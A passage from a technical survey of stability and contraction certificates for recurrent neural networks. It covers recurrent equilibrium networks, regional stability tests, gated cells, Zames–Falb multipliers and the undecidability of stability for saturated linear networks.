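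Dividing by e and λ gives the ordinary weights f/e, b/e and g/λ. The two extra numbers add no new networks, but they allow a contraction test that is linear in every unknown. The test requires this matrix to be positive definite:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2e − p | −g | f |
| −g | 2λ | b |
| f | b | p |

To see why this works, take two runs with the same inputs. Let δh be the difference between their states before a step and δh⁺ the difference after it. If the matrix is positive definite and δh is not zero, then

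(2e − p)δh² − 2g δh δz + 2λ δz² − (f δh + b δz)²/p > 0.

The last fraction equals (e²/p)(δh⁺)². Since (e − p)² is never negative, 2e − p is at most e²/p. The quantity V = (e²/p)δh² therefore falls by more than 2λδz(δv − δz), which is nonnegative by the slope inequality.

For robust RNNs, Revay and colleagues added a barrier to the training loss, a term that grows without limit as the matrix approaches the edge of the allowed set. They also shortened any step that would have left the set. They tested this on a simulated chain of four masses joined by springs and dampers. Each model had ten state variables and had to predict the position of the last mass from the force on the first. With inputs as strong as those in training, the robust RNN was about as accurate as an LSTM and much less sensitive to perturbations. With stronger or weaker inputs, the LSTM and the plain RNN quickly became less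 accurate, and the robust RNN without a prescribed gain bound did best throughout. Training the robust RNN took 37.6 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 18.7 for the LSTM and 10.1 for the plain RNN.

The recurrent equilibrium network (REN) eliminates the barrier. For any matrix X and any positive ε, XᵀX + εI is positive definite. Revay and colleagues let the optimiser choose X freely and compute the weights from it. In the one-neuron case, the construction works as follows:

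1. Choose any X, for example the matrix with rows (2, −1, 1), (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 1).
2. Compute XᵀX, which has rows (4, −2, 2), (−2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 6). This X is invertible, so we can leave out ε.
3. Match the entries to the test matrix. This gives p = 6, b = 1, f = 2, g = 2, λ = 1 and e = (4 + 6)/2 = 5.
4. Divide by e and λ to get the network h(t) = 0.4h(t−1) + 0.2φ(2h(t−1)).

Because the slope of φ lies between 0 and 1, each step multiplies the difference between two runs by a factor between 0.4 and 0.8. If we change the top right entry of X from 1 to 10, the network becomes roughly h(t) = 0.37h(t−1) − 0.15φ(2h(t−1)), and the factor lies between 0.07 and 0.37. Input weights and biases don't affect contraction, so they can take any values during training. To guarantee a particular perturbation bound γ, Revay and colleagues add further terms to XᵀX before computing the weights.

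Every value of X gives a contracting REN, so standard optimisers can train one without solving a semidefinite program. The guarantee of contraction also holds for an untrained network with a random X, so it is no evidence that a network has learned its task. Revay and colleagues use random values of X to build echo state networks, which keep their random recurrent weights and fit only the output layer to data.

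### What the construction includes and excludes

"Equilibrium" refers to neurons that can use one another's outputs as inputs within a single time step. With one neuron, z = φ(dz + c) has exactly one solution for every c if d is below 1. With a ReLU and d = 1, it has infinitely many solutions for c = 0 and none for positive c. The tutorial *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* notes that the contraction inequality contains the condition for a unique solution, so a REN is well-posed without a separate test. Computing the solution requires an iterative method at every time step. Revay and colleagues also describe a version that avoids the iteration by letting each neuron receive signals only from earlier ones. In their experience, it often works about as well.

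RENs include all stable linear systems, all deep feed-forward networks and earlier families of contracting RNNs. They exclude any network in which two runs with the same inputs, started from different initial states, may not converge to each other. A REN therefore cannot store one bit indefinitely and is unsuitable for tasks that depend on an early input after an arbitrarily long delay.

The construction also uses parameters less efficiently. In a test on vibration data from an F-16 fighter jet, Revay and colleagues gave every model about 118,000 trainable parameters. That allowed 340 neurons in a plain RNN, 170 in an LSTM, and 150 in a REN with 75 state variables. In the REN, 90,000 of those parameters were the entries of X, a 300 × 300 matrix. Many choices of X produce the same network, and the finished network needs only the weights.

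A REN can contain a deep network within each time step, but depth makes X larger because X has a row and a column for every neuron in every layer. For ten layers of 100 neurons, X would have more than a million entries, even though most pairs of layers have no direct connection.

Gokhale and colleagues (2026) handle depth differently. For a network that evolves in continuous time, they derive a formula that gives exactly the weight matrices that pass their contraction test with a rate of at least c:

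W = 2√(1−c) D S VᵀV − D²(VᵀV)²

Here D is diagonal with positive entries, V is invertible, and S is any matrix that never lengthens a vector. For a single neuron the formula gives every weight up to 1 − c, however negative. (In continuous time a weight of −2 is harmless, because the state moves gradually and cannot overshoot.)

One application of the formula is an image classifier that runs until it reaches a resting point and then gives an answer. Other neural networks compute its D, S, V and bias from the image. Those networks can have any depth, because any values they produce make the classifier contracting. The table below compares this classifier with two earlier ones that also find a resting point, monDEQ and the Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium network (LBEN).

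| Images | Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LBEN | – | 98.2% |
| Handwritten digits | monDEQ | 84,000 | 99.1% |
| Handwritten digits | Gokhale and colleagues | 89,000 | 99.33% |
| Small colour photographs | LBEN | – | 71.6% |
| Small colour photographs | monDEQ | 172,000 | 74.0% |
| Small colour photographs | Gokhale and colleagues | 134,000 | 78.27% |

Adding altered copies of the photographs to the training data raised accuracy to 82.30%, while a monDEQ with 854,000 parameters reached 82.0%. However, because the weights depend on the image, contraction no longer gives one perturbation bound for all images, whereas LBEN provides such a bound. All three designs restrict their weights, so the comparison does not measure how much accuracy the restriction loses relative to an unrestricted network. It also uses still images, not sequences.

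### Choosing the constraint during training

To train a REN with a prescribed gain bound, the engineer must choose the bound first. If it is too small, the network cannot represent the function it has to learn, and if it is too large, the system around the network may converge slowly or lose its guarantee. In *Learning Integral Quadratic Constraints with Applications to Observer Design*, Virdis, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) instead learn the bound during training.

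An observer is a program that estimates a machine's full state from partial measurements. It runs a model of the machine and corrects the model's state whenever the prediction differs from the measurement. Here, a neural network learns the unknown part of the machine's behaviour. The multiplier here is the matrix of a single quadratic constraint on the whole network. The constraint can be a Lipschitz bound, which sets the same limit on how steeply the network's output can change in every direction, or it can allow steeper changes in some directions than in others.

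Before training, Virdis and colleagues solve a semidefinite program for each of several convergence rates. Each solution contains a multiplier, a matrix P and a correction gain for the observer. For a fixed rate, the inequality is linear in P, the multiplier and the product of P and the correction gain. A weighted average of solutions is therefore also a solution, with a rate at least as good as the slowest. Training adjusts the averaging weights together with the network. A softmax keeps these weights positive with a sum of 1, so the inequality holds throughout and training needs no further semidefinite programs.

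The method was tested on a linear system with two state variables, one of them measured, and an unknown term that changes with a slope of up to 0.7 in one direction. The certified networks had ten neurons and no internal memory.

| Network | Mean squared error on test data | Final error of the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz multipliers only | 7.5 × 10⁻² | 0.052 |
| General multipliers | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0019 |
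| Both kinds | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0018 |
| Unconstrained, similar size | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
| Unconstrained, 50 neurons per layer | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | – |

The general multipliers gave a smaller error than the unconstrained networks, but a larger one for the two unknown terms with the smallest maximum slopes, 0.05 and 0.1. Learning the multiplier was only slightly better than using the best of six fixed multipliers, whose error was within a factor of two of the learned one's. However, errors across the six varied by more than five orders of magnitude, so a poor choice of fixed multiplier would have greatly increased the error.

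The certified convergence was slow. For the general multipliers, the guaranteed factor for V was 0.994 per step, so the certified bound on the estimation error halved about every 230 steps. In simulation the error fell faster, from 14 to about 0.002 within 400 steps. The designer can require a faster rate by leaving the slow solutions out of the average, but the network then cannot represent functions as steep.

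The network with Lipschitz multipliers also satisfied its inequality throughout training, but it could not learn the unknown term because no Lipschitz certificate for this system allowed a slope above 0.155, far below the required 0.7. The inequality ensures that the observer's initial error decays, but the difference between the true term and the learned one acts as a disturbance at every step. The contraction guarantee does not bound this disturbance, so Virdis and colleagues had to measure it on test data.

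## Trained networks with biases, several resting states or gates

Ordinary training does not force a network to contract, as the construction of a recurrent equilibrium network does, so a network that has learned to remember something may have several resting states. A network with several resting states is not globally stable, so no method can give it a global certificate. It may still be possible to prove that each resting state attracts every run that starts in some region around it.

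### A neuron that remembers one bit

The smallest example is the earlier tanh neuron with a recurrent weight of 2 and no input:

h(t) = tanh(2h(t−1))

The neuron can rest at 0, at about 0.958 or at about −0.958. Every positive start leads to 0.958 and every negative start to −0.958, so the neuron permanently stores the sign of its first state. Control engineers call the set of starting states that lead to a resting state its region of attraction. For 0.958, this region is all positive numbers.

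Part of this can be proved from the slope of tanh(2h), which is 2(1 − tanh²(2h)) and is below 1 when h is above 0.441. Any two runs in that range approach each other, and they never leave it, because the next state is always above 0.707. Closer to zero, runs move apart at first. For example, runs that start at 0.05 and 0.1 reach about 0.10 and 0.20 after one step.

Convergence to the resting state requires less, since only the distance between the run and 0.958 has to shrink, so it is enough to consider chords with one end at the resting point. The table gives the largest factor by which one step can multiply a distance when h is at or above the given value.

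| Lowest h | Distance between any two runs | Distance to the resting state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| 0.441 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 1.92 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.99 |

The last column reaches 1 only at h = 0, so a sector centred on the resting point works for every closed range of positive states, which is almost the whole region of attraction.

### How a bias moves the sector

Centring the sector also handles biases. Suppose a network with biases rests at h*, and let v* = Wh* + b be the input to its activation functions there. If we measure each signal from its resting value, the biases cancel. Each activation function becomes φ(v* + δ) − φ(v*), where δ is the input's deviation from v*. This function is zero at δ = 0, so it can have a sector.

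In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) call this an offset sector and tighten it on a bounded range, much as one can with the ordinary sector of tanh. In the memory neuron, v* is 1.915. If v stays between 0.2 and 3.63, the offset sector is [0.024, 0.443]. With a recurrent weight of 2, stability requires the sector's upper limit to be below 0.5, which this sector satisfies but the general sector [0, 1] does not.

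A bias can also change whether the network is globally stable. With a bias of 1, the neuron h(t) = tanh(2h(t−1) + 1) has only one resting state, at 0.995. On the graph of tanh against its input v, the steepest chord from that point has a slope of 0.44, so each step multiplies the distance to the resting state by at most 2 × 0.44 = 0.88, from any start. The number of stable resting states drops from two to one at a bias of about 0.533. A test that uses only W and the slope limits cannot distinguish these cases.

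The second neuron still isn't contracting for every input, because a constant input acts like a bias. An input of −1 cancels the bias of 1 and restores both memories. A network that passes the contraction test has exactly one resting state for every constant input, because the test's result doesn't depend on the biases.

In a network with many neurons, centring the sectors usually gives each neuron its own shifted activation function, because the entries of v* differ. The inequalities that link neurons with a common function, and the products of ReLU values, then contain constant terms and no longer fit the simple quadratic form.

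### Memory against contraction

If a network contracts at a rate of ρ = 0.9 per step, 100 steps multiply a difference in its state by at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, apart from a constant factor that depends on P. Almost nothing of the first input remains. To keep a tenth of a difference for 100 steps, ρ must be at least 0.977. The bound on the effect of small perturbations at every step is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ), so this increase in ρ raises it from 10g to about 44g, where g is a constant. Keeping a tenth for 10,000 steps raises the bound to about 4,300g.

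A regional guarantee can avoid this conflict. With an input added, the memory neuron becomes h(t) = tanh(2h(t−1) + x(t)). If every input lies between −0.4 and 0.4, a state that starts between 0.873 and 1 stays in that range forever, and by symmetry the same holds for the negative states. Within either range, the slope is at most 0.48. Two runs that store the same bit and receive the same inputs therefore converge quickly, so small disturbances fade, while two runs that store different bits never meet. Stronger inputs can overwrite the bit. From the resting state at 0.958, a single input below −1.915 or a sustained input below about −0.533 is enough.

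### Proving stability inside a region

For networks with many neurons, Yin and colleagues automated the regional argument. They studied a linear machine with a feed-forward network as its controller, which forms the same kind of loop as an RNN. Their method has three steps:

1. Assume limits on the inputs of the first layer's activation functions, centred on the resting point. Propagate these limits through the later layers as intervals, and compute an offset sector for every neuron.
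2. Search for a matrix P and multipliers that prove that V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*) decreases whenever the sectors hold, where x is the machine's state and x* its resting state.
3. Require the ellipsoid V(x) ≤ 1 to respect the assumed limits. For neuron i, the condition is wᵢP⁻¹wᵢᵀ ≤ rᵢ², where wᵢ is its row of weights and rᵢ the distance from the resting value to the limit.

The second and third conditions are linear matrix inequalities, so a solver can handle them together. If it finds a solution, every run that starts in the ellipsoid stays there and converges to the resting state. In the memory neuron, the limits 0.2 and 3.63 give r = 1.715, so the largest permitted ellipsoid is the interval from 0.1 to 1.815.

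Wide limits permit a large ellipsoid but make the sectors looser. Yin and colleagues fixed the limits before running the solver. They demonstrated the method on an inverted pendulum and on the steering of a car with an imprecisely known actuator. For the car, they needed a version that adds IQCs for the uncertain parts. IQCs can also link consecutive time steps of the activation functions.

*Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* (2026) uses the same procedure to compute local sectors for a network that controls a reaction-diffusion process, such as heat spreading through a reacting material, by acting only at its boundary.

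### Loops that cannot pass a global test

La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, identify a common type of control loop for which the global test always fails. The sector [0, 1] contains both φ(v) = v and φ(v) = 0. A loop that passes the test must therefore be stable both when every activation function returns its input and when every one returns zero, and the same quadratic V must prove stability in both cases.

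Many controllers include an integrator, which adds up the difference between the target and the output so that the output settles exactly on target. If the activation functions return zero, nothing corrects this sum and it never decays. The outputs of tanh are bounded, so the sum can change only by a limited amount per step, however large it is. It therefore cannot decay at a geometric rate from every start, as the test would certify, so a better solver would not help.

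La Bella and colleagues offer two regional tests. Both require the loop to be stable when every activation function returns its input, which is how tanh behaves near zero.

The first test compares tanh with clip(v), which equals v between −1 and 1 and stays at the nearer limit outside that range. The difference clip(v) − tanh(v) lies in the narrow sector [0, 0.2384]. The clipping function itself satisfies

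(v − clip(v)) (clip(v) + s) ≥ 0

for every s between −1 and 1. The first factor is nonzero only if clip(v) is 1 or −1, in which case it has the same sign as clip(v), and adding s cannot reverse that sign. The solver chooses s as a linear function of the state, and the certificate applies where s stays within its limits. The solver thus chooses the shape of the region along with P.

The second test raises the lower limit of the sector. For instance, tanh(v) is at least half of v for v between 0 and 1.915. The procedure tries several lower limits, solves an LMI for each, and keeps the largest ellipsoid.

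La Bella and colleagues used both tests to design controllers for a simulated chemical process, in which the flow of an alkaline solution controls the pH. They modeled the process with an echo state network trained on 30,000 measurements, which had a fit of 73% on validation data. With an integrator in the loop, they found no controller using the global test, but they found one with each regional test. The first regional test gave the larger region but had numerical problems when the model had more than three states. The second worked at every size they tried, up to 50 states. Stricter performance requirements reduced overshoot in simulation but also shrank the certified region.

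The region is certified only for the model, and since the model's fit is 73%, the real process may behave differently. La Bella and colleagues point out that the certificate covers every activation function that satisfies the same inequalities. This provides some robustness, but it does not bound the model's error.

*Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* (Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to differences between two runs. It raises the lower slope limit instead of the sector limit. The slope of tanh, for example, is at least ½ when v is between −0.881 and 0.881. A higher slope limit makes the main inequality easier to satisfy but shrinks the range of v in which the limit holds. Some limit always allows the inequality to be satisfied if linear feedback can stabilise the model near rest and the measurements reveal any part of the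 state that doesn't decay by itself. The resulting region may still be too small to contain the effects of disturbances and measurement noise, in which case the method finds no controller.

One solution is to plan a path into the small region. Ravasio and colleagues do this with model predictive control, so the certified feedback law only has to guarantee convergence from the end of the planned path. Their pH model had eight states and five tanh neurons. Compared with using the feedback law alone, planning enlarged the region where the controller worked, and planning ten steps ahead enlarged it much more than planning three. Computing each control action took 0.34 seconds on average, compared with 15 seconds between samples in the process data.

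The machine being controlled can also rule out global stability. Detailleur and colleagues give an example in which one state variable grows by 5% per step and the controller can change it by at most 0.1. Once the variable reaches 2, it grows by at least as much as the controller can correct, so no controller can bring it back to zero. They trained a ReLU network with two layers of five neurons to imitate a predictive controller. After seven rounds, their polynomial method had found a region of attraction that was smaller than the set of states the predictive controller could handle, but included some states outside that set.

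### Faster tests when no state is negative

If a system's states can never become negative, a linear function can replace the quadratic V. In *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, Montazeri and Siami (2025) bound a whole controller network Φ by two linear functions of its input y, γ₁y ≤ Φ(y) ≤ γ₂y. They then check that the closed-loop matrix with γ₁ has no negative off-diagonal entries, which keeps the states non-negative, and that the closed-loop linear system with γ₂ is stable.

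Montazeri and Siami report that this approach runs orders of magnitude faster than an IQC-based method and certifies some systems that the IQC-based method cannot. It also covers delays of any length. The related paper *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) uses the same two conditions to estimate regions of attraction.

This approach handles biases poorly because it converts them into slopes instead of moving the sector. If a single input y lies between 0.5 and 2, a bias of 0.1 lies between 0.05y and 0.2y. If y can be as small as 0.01, the upper slope rises to 10. For inputs near zero, the method therefore needs a network without biases or a shift of coordinates.

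### Learning the region together with the model

A model that is globally stable by construction cannot accurately represent a system that is stable only in a region. In *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) instead built a model that is stable only in a limited region. Their model is a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a network computes the state's rate of change in continuous time.

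The method trains two networks together. One proposes a direction of motion, and the other defines a function V that is zero at the resting state and positive elsewhere. A final layer corrects the proposed motion so that V changes at the rate −(1 − V²) times a positive quantity. V falls towards zero wherever it is below 1 and stays constant where it equals 1. The region of attraction of the learned model is therefore exactly the set where V is below 1, and it can have a far less regular shape than an ellipsoid.

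Harting and colleagues tested how well this set matched the true region for three systems with two state variables. The comparison method uses sums of squares to search for a polynomial V. Precision is the share of points assigned to the region that actually converge.

| System | Accuracy, learned region | Accuracy, sums of squares | Precision, learned region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, mild | 0.988 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
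| Van der Pol oscillator, strong | 0.979 | 0.848 | 0.993 |
| Two-machine power system | 0.965 | 0.648 | 0.967 |

The oscillators run backwards in time, which makes their resting state stable. The sum-of-squares regions had a precision of 1.000 in all three cases, but that method needs the system's equations. Harting and colleagues' model learns from recorded runs instead. Its region is exact for the model but does not certify convergence for the system that produced the data. For the power system, about 3% of the points in the learned region do not converge.

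On the mild oscillator, the average relative error of the predicted runs was 0.018, compared with 0.603 for a globally stable model. On the power system, the globally stable model had the lower error, 0.075 against 0.162. Harting and colleagues explain that a small change to that system's equations makes it globally stable, so assuming global stability reduces accuracy only slightly there. Extending their design to several resting states remains an open problem.

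### Gates multiply two signals

LSTMs and GRUs use gates to decide how much of the old state to keep. In a GRU, each entry of the state follows

h(t) = (1 − g(t)) h(t−1) + g(t) c(t),

where c(t) is a candidate for the new value, computed with tanh, and the gate g(t) lies between 0 and 1. The network computes the gate from the input and the previous state using a sigmoid. When g(t) is near 0, the cell holds its value, and when it is near 1, the cell replaces it. A second gate multiplies the old state inside the candidate.

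These products do not fit the two-box form, because the linear box cannot multiply two signals and each activation function in the other box takes a single number. Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, show that standard GRUs and LSTMs are therefore incompatible with the usual stability theorems for Lur'e systems. Recurrent equilibrium networks also consist of linear maps and scalar activation functions, so an LSTM would at least need rewriting to be one, although Detailleur and colleagues list LSTMs among them.

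One possible rewriting uses the identity

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)².

On a bounded range, each square is a scalar function with limited slope and can serve as an activation function, but the result is loose. If a is a gate between 0 and 1 and b lies between −1 and 1, changing b changes the product by at most the same amount. The separate slope limits for the two squares allow a change twice as large. Polynomial methods avoid this looseness because the product is a polynomial equation, although they still need to approximate tanh and the sigmoid.

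Hilgert and Schwung instead changed the cell so that its update fits the two boxes, while keeping a form of gating. The new cell predicted as accurately as standard GRUs and LSTMs on CMAPSS, a NASA benchmark of simulated jet-engine wear. They then used such a network to estimate an unmeasured quantity in a boiler's control loop, and proved global stability with an LMI for a linearised model of the boiler.

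For standard gated cells, the published conditions mostly rely on worst-case limits. A one-neuron cell shows how much this can cost. Let c = tanh(wh + ux), with w between 0 and 1, and let the gate respond to the state with weight k > 0. For two runs with the same inputs, one step multiplies the difference between their states by at most

1 − g(1 − w) + k/2.

The last term combines the sigmoid's steepest slope, ¼, with the largest possible gap between candidate and state, 2. If w = ½ and the gate can close to 0.01, the cell passes only if k is below 0.01, so the gate can barely depend on the state. But the sigmoid is steepest when the gate is half open and nearly flat when it is almost closed. If we replace ¼ with the actual slope, g(1 − g), in the same argument, the cell passes for any k up to 0.25.

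Two stability properties are common in this literature. Input-to-state stability bounds the state by a term that decays over time plus a term that depends on the size of the inputs. Incremental input-to-state stability bounds the difference between two runs in the same way, using the difference between their inputs. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) gives sufficient conditions on a GRU's weights for both properties. An engineer can enforce these conditions during training or check them afterward. *Recurrent Neural Network-based Internal Model Control design for stable nonlinear systems* (2021) applies a condition for the incremental property to each layer of a deep GRU.

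For LSTMs, *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) measures the state by its largest entry and also treats each layer separately. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) relaxes an earlier LSTM condition by first finding a smaller set that the state cannot leave. Tighter limits on the state imply tighter limits on the gates, so more networks satisfy the condition.

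Some gated cells contract, such as the small LSTM whose interval box grew wide even though disturbances faded. But in 2025, Hilgert and Schwung knew of no stability test for gated networks that avoided excessive conservatism without restricting the architecture or activation functions.

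## Why stable networks can fail the test

The single-step test rejects the ReLU neuron with a recurrent weight of −2, although that neuron is stable. A stable network can be rejected for three reasons. First, the constraints may also allow another activation function that makes the loop unstable. Second, the loop may be stable for every function the constraints allow, but the solver has too few multipliers to prove it. Third, no algorithm that always finishes can recognise every stable network, even if it describes the activation function exactly.

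### One unstable function in the class

Consider a loop with one activation function and two stored values:

v(t+1) = 1.8 v(t) − 0.81 v(t−1) − φ(v(t))

Suppose φ(0) = 0 and the slopes of φ lie between 0 and k. (Earlier examples kept the slopes between 0 and 1 and varied the strength of the feedback, which is equivalent.) If φ(v) = kv, the loop is linear, and it is stable for every k below 3.61.

A function that rises in steps can make the same loop oscillate at a much lower slope limit. Let φ be odd, and join the points (0, 0), (0.61, 0.8281), (1.18, 0.8281) and (1.79, 1.6562) with straight lines. The slope of each piece is either 0 or 0.8281/0.61, which is about 1.3575. The loop then has a run that repeats every six steps and never decays:

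| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(t) | 1.18 | 1.79 | 0.61 | −1.18 | −1.79 | −0.61 |
| φ(v(t)) | 0.8281 | 1.6562 | 0.8281 | −0.8281 | −1.6562 | −0.8281 |

Each value of v follows from the two before it. For example, 1.8 · 1.79 − 0.81 · 1.18 − 1.6562 = 0.61.

A proof that uses only the slope limits and oddness of φ must also apply to this function. For k ≥ 1.3575, no such proof can exist, even for φ(v) = 2v, although the loop is stable with that choice.

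*Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture* (Seiler and Carrasco, 2020) finds such functions by working backwards from a cosine as the output of the activation function (the bottom row of the table is six samples of one). A stable linear system responds to a cosine with another cosine of the same frequency, rescaled and shifted in time, which gives one input-output pair for each step of the cycle. If larger inputs always go with larger or equal outputs, a function that never decreases passes through all the pairs. For a cycle of T steps, this happens when the shift is within an angle of π/T of perfect alignment. A formula then gives the smallest slope limit for each frequency, and a search over many frequencies finds the best one.

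If φ need not be odd, the best counterexample for this loop has a slope limit of 1.3028373 and produces a seven-step cycle. Zames–Falb multipliers prove stability for all slopes up to 1.3028317, so the test is almost exact here. Nearly all of the gap between 1.30 and the linear limit of 3.61 is therefore due to the breadth of the class of functions. Requiring φ to be odd raises the certified limit to 1.3511, and the example above shows that the true limit for odd functions is at most 1.3575.

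Constraints tailored to a single activation function can improve the test far more, as Vahedi Noori and colleagues found for the ReLU loop that is stable at every feedback strength.

### Too few multipliers for the class

The close match at 1.3028 suggests that Zames–Falb multipliers might always reach the true limit of the class. Carrasco conjectured that if a loop is stable for every increasing activation function, with one gain bound that holds for all of them, then some Zames–Falb multiplier proves it.

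Su, Seiler and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers*, divided a possible proof into parts. They showed that the underlying inequalities describe exactly which pairs of signals an increasing function can produce, provided the weights may change over time. They also showed that if a multiplier with changing weights works, one with fixed weights does too. They could not show that some function destabilises the loop whenever no multiplier exists. The usual theorem for this step, the lossless S-procedure, handles only finitely many inequalities, but a run of unlimited length needs infinitely many.

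Kharitenko and Scherer (2022), in *On the exactness of a stability test for Lur'e systems*, found a reason to doubt the conjecture. They couple d copies of the linear system through one function of d variables that satisfies the higher-dimensional counterpart of the slope limits. Any Zames–Falb certificate for the single loop also certifies the coupled copies, because one can write the inequality d times and add the results. If any such coupling is unstable, the multipliers therefore cannot certify the single loop, even if that loop is stable.

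They also proved the converse, that if no multiplier exists, some number of copies with some permitted coupling has an arbitrarily large gain. Zames–Falb multipliers are therefore exact for coupled copies, and Carrasco's conjecture amounts to the claim that coupling never makes the worst case worse. Kharitenko and Scherer suspected that coupling can do so, because robust control has a similar test that is exact for enlarged systems but not for the original ones.

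Their example was the loop

v(t+1) = −1.8 v(t) − 0.9 v(t−1) + 1.1 z(t) + 0.6 z(t−1),  z(t) = φ(v(t)).

With φ(v) = kv, the loop is stable up to k = 3.7/1.7, or about 2.176. Zames–Falb multipliers certify stability for slope limits up to about 1.84. Just above that, five coupled copies of the loop can oscillate with a period of five steps. For a single loop, however, Seiler and Carrasco's construction gives a destabilising function only at slope limits of 2.1471 and above. Nobody knew whether the single loop was stable for slope limits between 1.84 and 2.147.

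In July 2026, Kharitenko proved that it is stable over almost all of that range, which disproves the conjecture. The proof uses a larger family of inequalities. After a change of variables that removes the upper slope limit, a Zames–Falb inequality contains only products of an input and an output. Kharitenko also allows products of two inputs or two outputs, and accepts any quadratic inequality that holds for every increasing function with φ(0) = 0.

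Sorting N consecutive inputs together with 0 shows which quadratic forms qualify. Since φ is increasing and φ(0) = 0, the outputs sort in the same order. Every input and output is then a sum of nonnegative gaps between neighbouring values, with a minus sign for values below zero. The quadratic form must therefore be copositive in the 2N gaps for each of the (N+1)! possible orderings. The complete set of constraints for ReLU uses the same idea, with sign patterns instead of orderings. Kharitenko replaced copositivity with the same stricter condition that solvers use for the ReLU constraints.

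| Time steps considered together (N) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orderings | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 |
| Slope limit, Zames–Falb | 0.2845 | 0.8035 | 1.7046 | 1.7336 | 1.8315 |
| Slope limit, copositive test | 0.3317 | 1.2304 | 2.0784 | 2.1466 | 2.1466 |

With five steps, the copositive test proves stability for slope limits up to 2.1466, within 0.0005 of the smallest slope limit at which instability has been shown. Zames–Falb multipliers of any length prove stability only up to about 14% below that limit.

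To rule out rounding errors, Kharitenko also published an exact certificate for a slope limit of 2 with N = 4. It consists of two 8 × 8 matrices whose entries are fractions with denominator 100,000, so anyone can check the inequalities in exact arithmetic.

The AI model ChatGPT 5.5 Pro contributed a small example showing that the larger family contains something new. For any two points (v₁, z₁) and (v₂, z₂) on the graph of an increasing function through the origin,

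v₁² + v₂² + z₁² + z₂² + 1.5 v₁z₁ + 2 v₂z₁ − 4 v₁z₂ + 1.5 v₂z₂ ≥ 0.

No combination of Zames–Falb inequalities and sums of squares gives this result, because together they supply at most 3.5 of the 4 needed for the term −4v₁z₂. Squares supply at most 2, since (v₁ − z₂)² contains −2v₁z₂. A Zames–Falb inequality supplies at most its coefficient on v₂z₂. That coefficient must be 1.5, because the term 2v₂z₁ uses up the squares v₂² and z₁² and leaves none to adjust the v₂z₂ term.

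The copositive test is practical only for very small problems. The sorting rule for time steps also applies to neurons that share an activation function, so ten neurons at a single step would already have 11! orderings, almost 40 million.

Missing inequalities also weaken perturbation bounds. Vahedi Noori and colleagues initially conjectured that, for the difference between two runs of a ReLU layer, the slope inequalities for the separate neurons might give every valid quadratic constraint. They found others, including

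(δv₁ − δv₂)² + 2 δz₁δz₂ ≥ 0.

If the two inputs change in the same direction, the outputs do too, and neither term is negative. If they change in opposite directions, δz₁δz₂ is at least δv₁δv₂, so the total is at least δv₁² + δv₂². This link between neurons is valid, unlike the false inequality in the original LipSDP. Adding such links did not improve the bound on the small test network, but using the complete set did.

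### What no algorithm can decide

Suppose an engineer could describe the activation function perfectly and use every valid inequality. Some stable networks would still escape any test that always finishes. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, proved this for networks of the form

h(t) = clip(W h(t−1)),

where clip limits each entry to between −1 and 1, as before. This is a plain RNN without inputs or biases. No algorithm can decide, for every matrix W of fractions, whether all runs converge to zero.

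The results on reachability also simulate a Turing machine, but they ask about particular starting and target states. Stability concerns every starting state at once, including states that encode no tape. Blondel and colleagues therefore use a theorem by Hooper, which states that no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine halts from every possible configuration, meaning every combination of internal state and tape contents. They first build a network with several layers per update and four numbers in its state:

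- Two numbers encode the machine's configuration, and each update carries out one step of the machine.
- One number is an alarm. It stays at 0 as long as the encoded machine has not halted, and becomes positive if the machine halts or the encoding is invalid.
- The last number is a fuse. It can stay at 1 only if the alarm stays at 0 forever. Otherwise, it falls to exactly 0 and sets the rest of the state to 0.

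The fuse uses the function clip(2 clip(x) − clip(2x)), which leaves 1 unchanged but doubles the gap between 1 and any number slightly below it. Starting from 0.9, repeated application gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0. The alarm therefore only has to push the fuse slightly below 1 once for it to fall to zero.

If the machine halts from every configuration, every run of the network ends at zero. If the machine can run forever from some configuration, the network has a run in which the fuse stays at 1. An algorithm that decided stability would therefore solve Hooper's problem. To turn the layers into a plain RNN, Blondel and colleagues give each layer its own neurons and pass the signal through one layer per time step. The fuse also replaces the biases, since it supplies the constant 1 that they would multiply.

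A sound test that confirms every stable network of this type must run forever on some networks. The matrix inequality always gives an answer, so it must reject some stable networks. One procedure does confirm every stable network. It first checks that all eigenvalues of W have absolute value below 1. Then, starting from the whole cube of states between −1 and 1, it computes which states are possible after one step, two steps and so on. Once all the possible states lie strictly inside the cube, no neuron reaches its limit again, and the network behaves like a stable linear one. On some unstable networks, the procedure never ends.

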